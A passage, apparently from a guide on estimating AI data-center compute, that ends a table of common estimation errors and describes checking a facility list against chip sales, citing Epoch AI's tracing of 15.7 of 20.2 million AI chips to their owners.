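| HPC read as AI training | Too high if the work isn't AI; otherwise only training is too high | Identify the chips and the tenant's business |
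| All AI capacity assumed to be for training | Too high for training; too low for chips if the estimate starts from electricity use | Look for a developer's account of a specific training run, or use a fast power meter |

An analyst can also check the whole list against the number of chips manufacturers have sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. If the list implies that a company runs twice as many chips as it owns or rents, it probably contains double counting or gross power figures. The check is less useful when the list's total is too low, because the missing chips could be in unlisted data centers, in warehouses, or in halls that the list still describes as mines.
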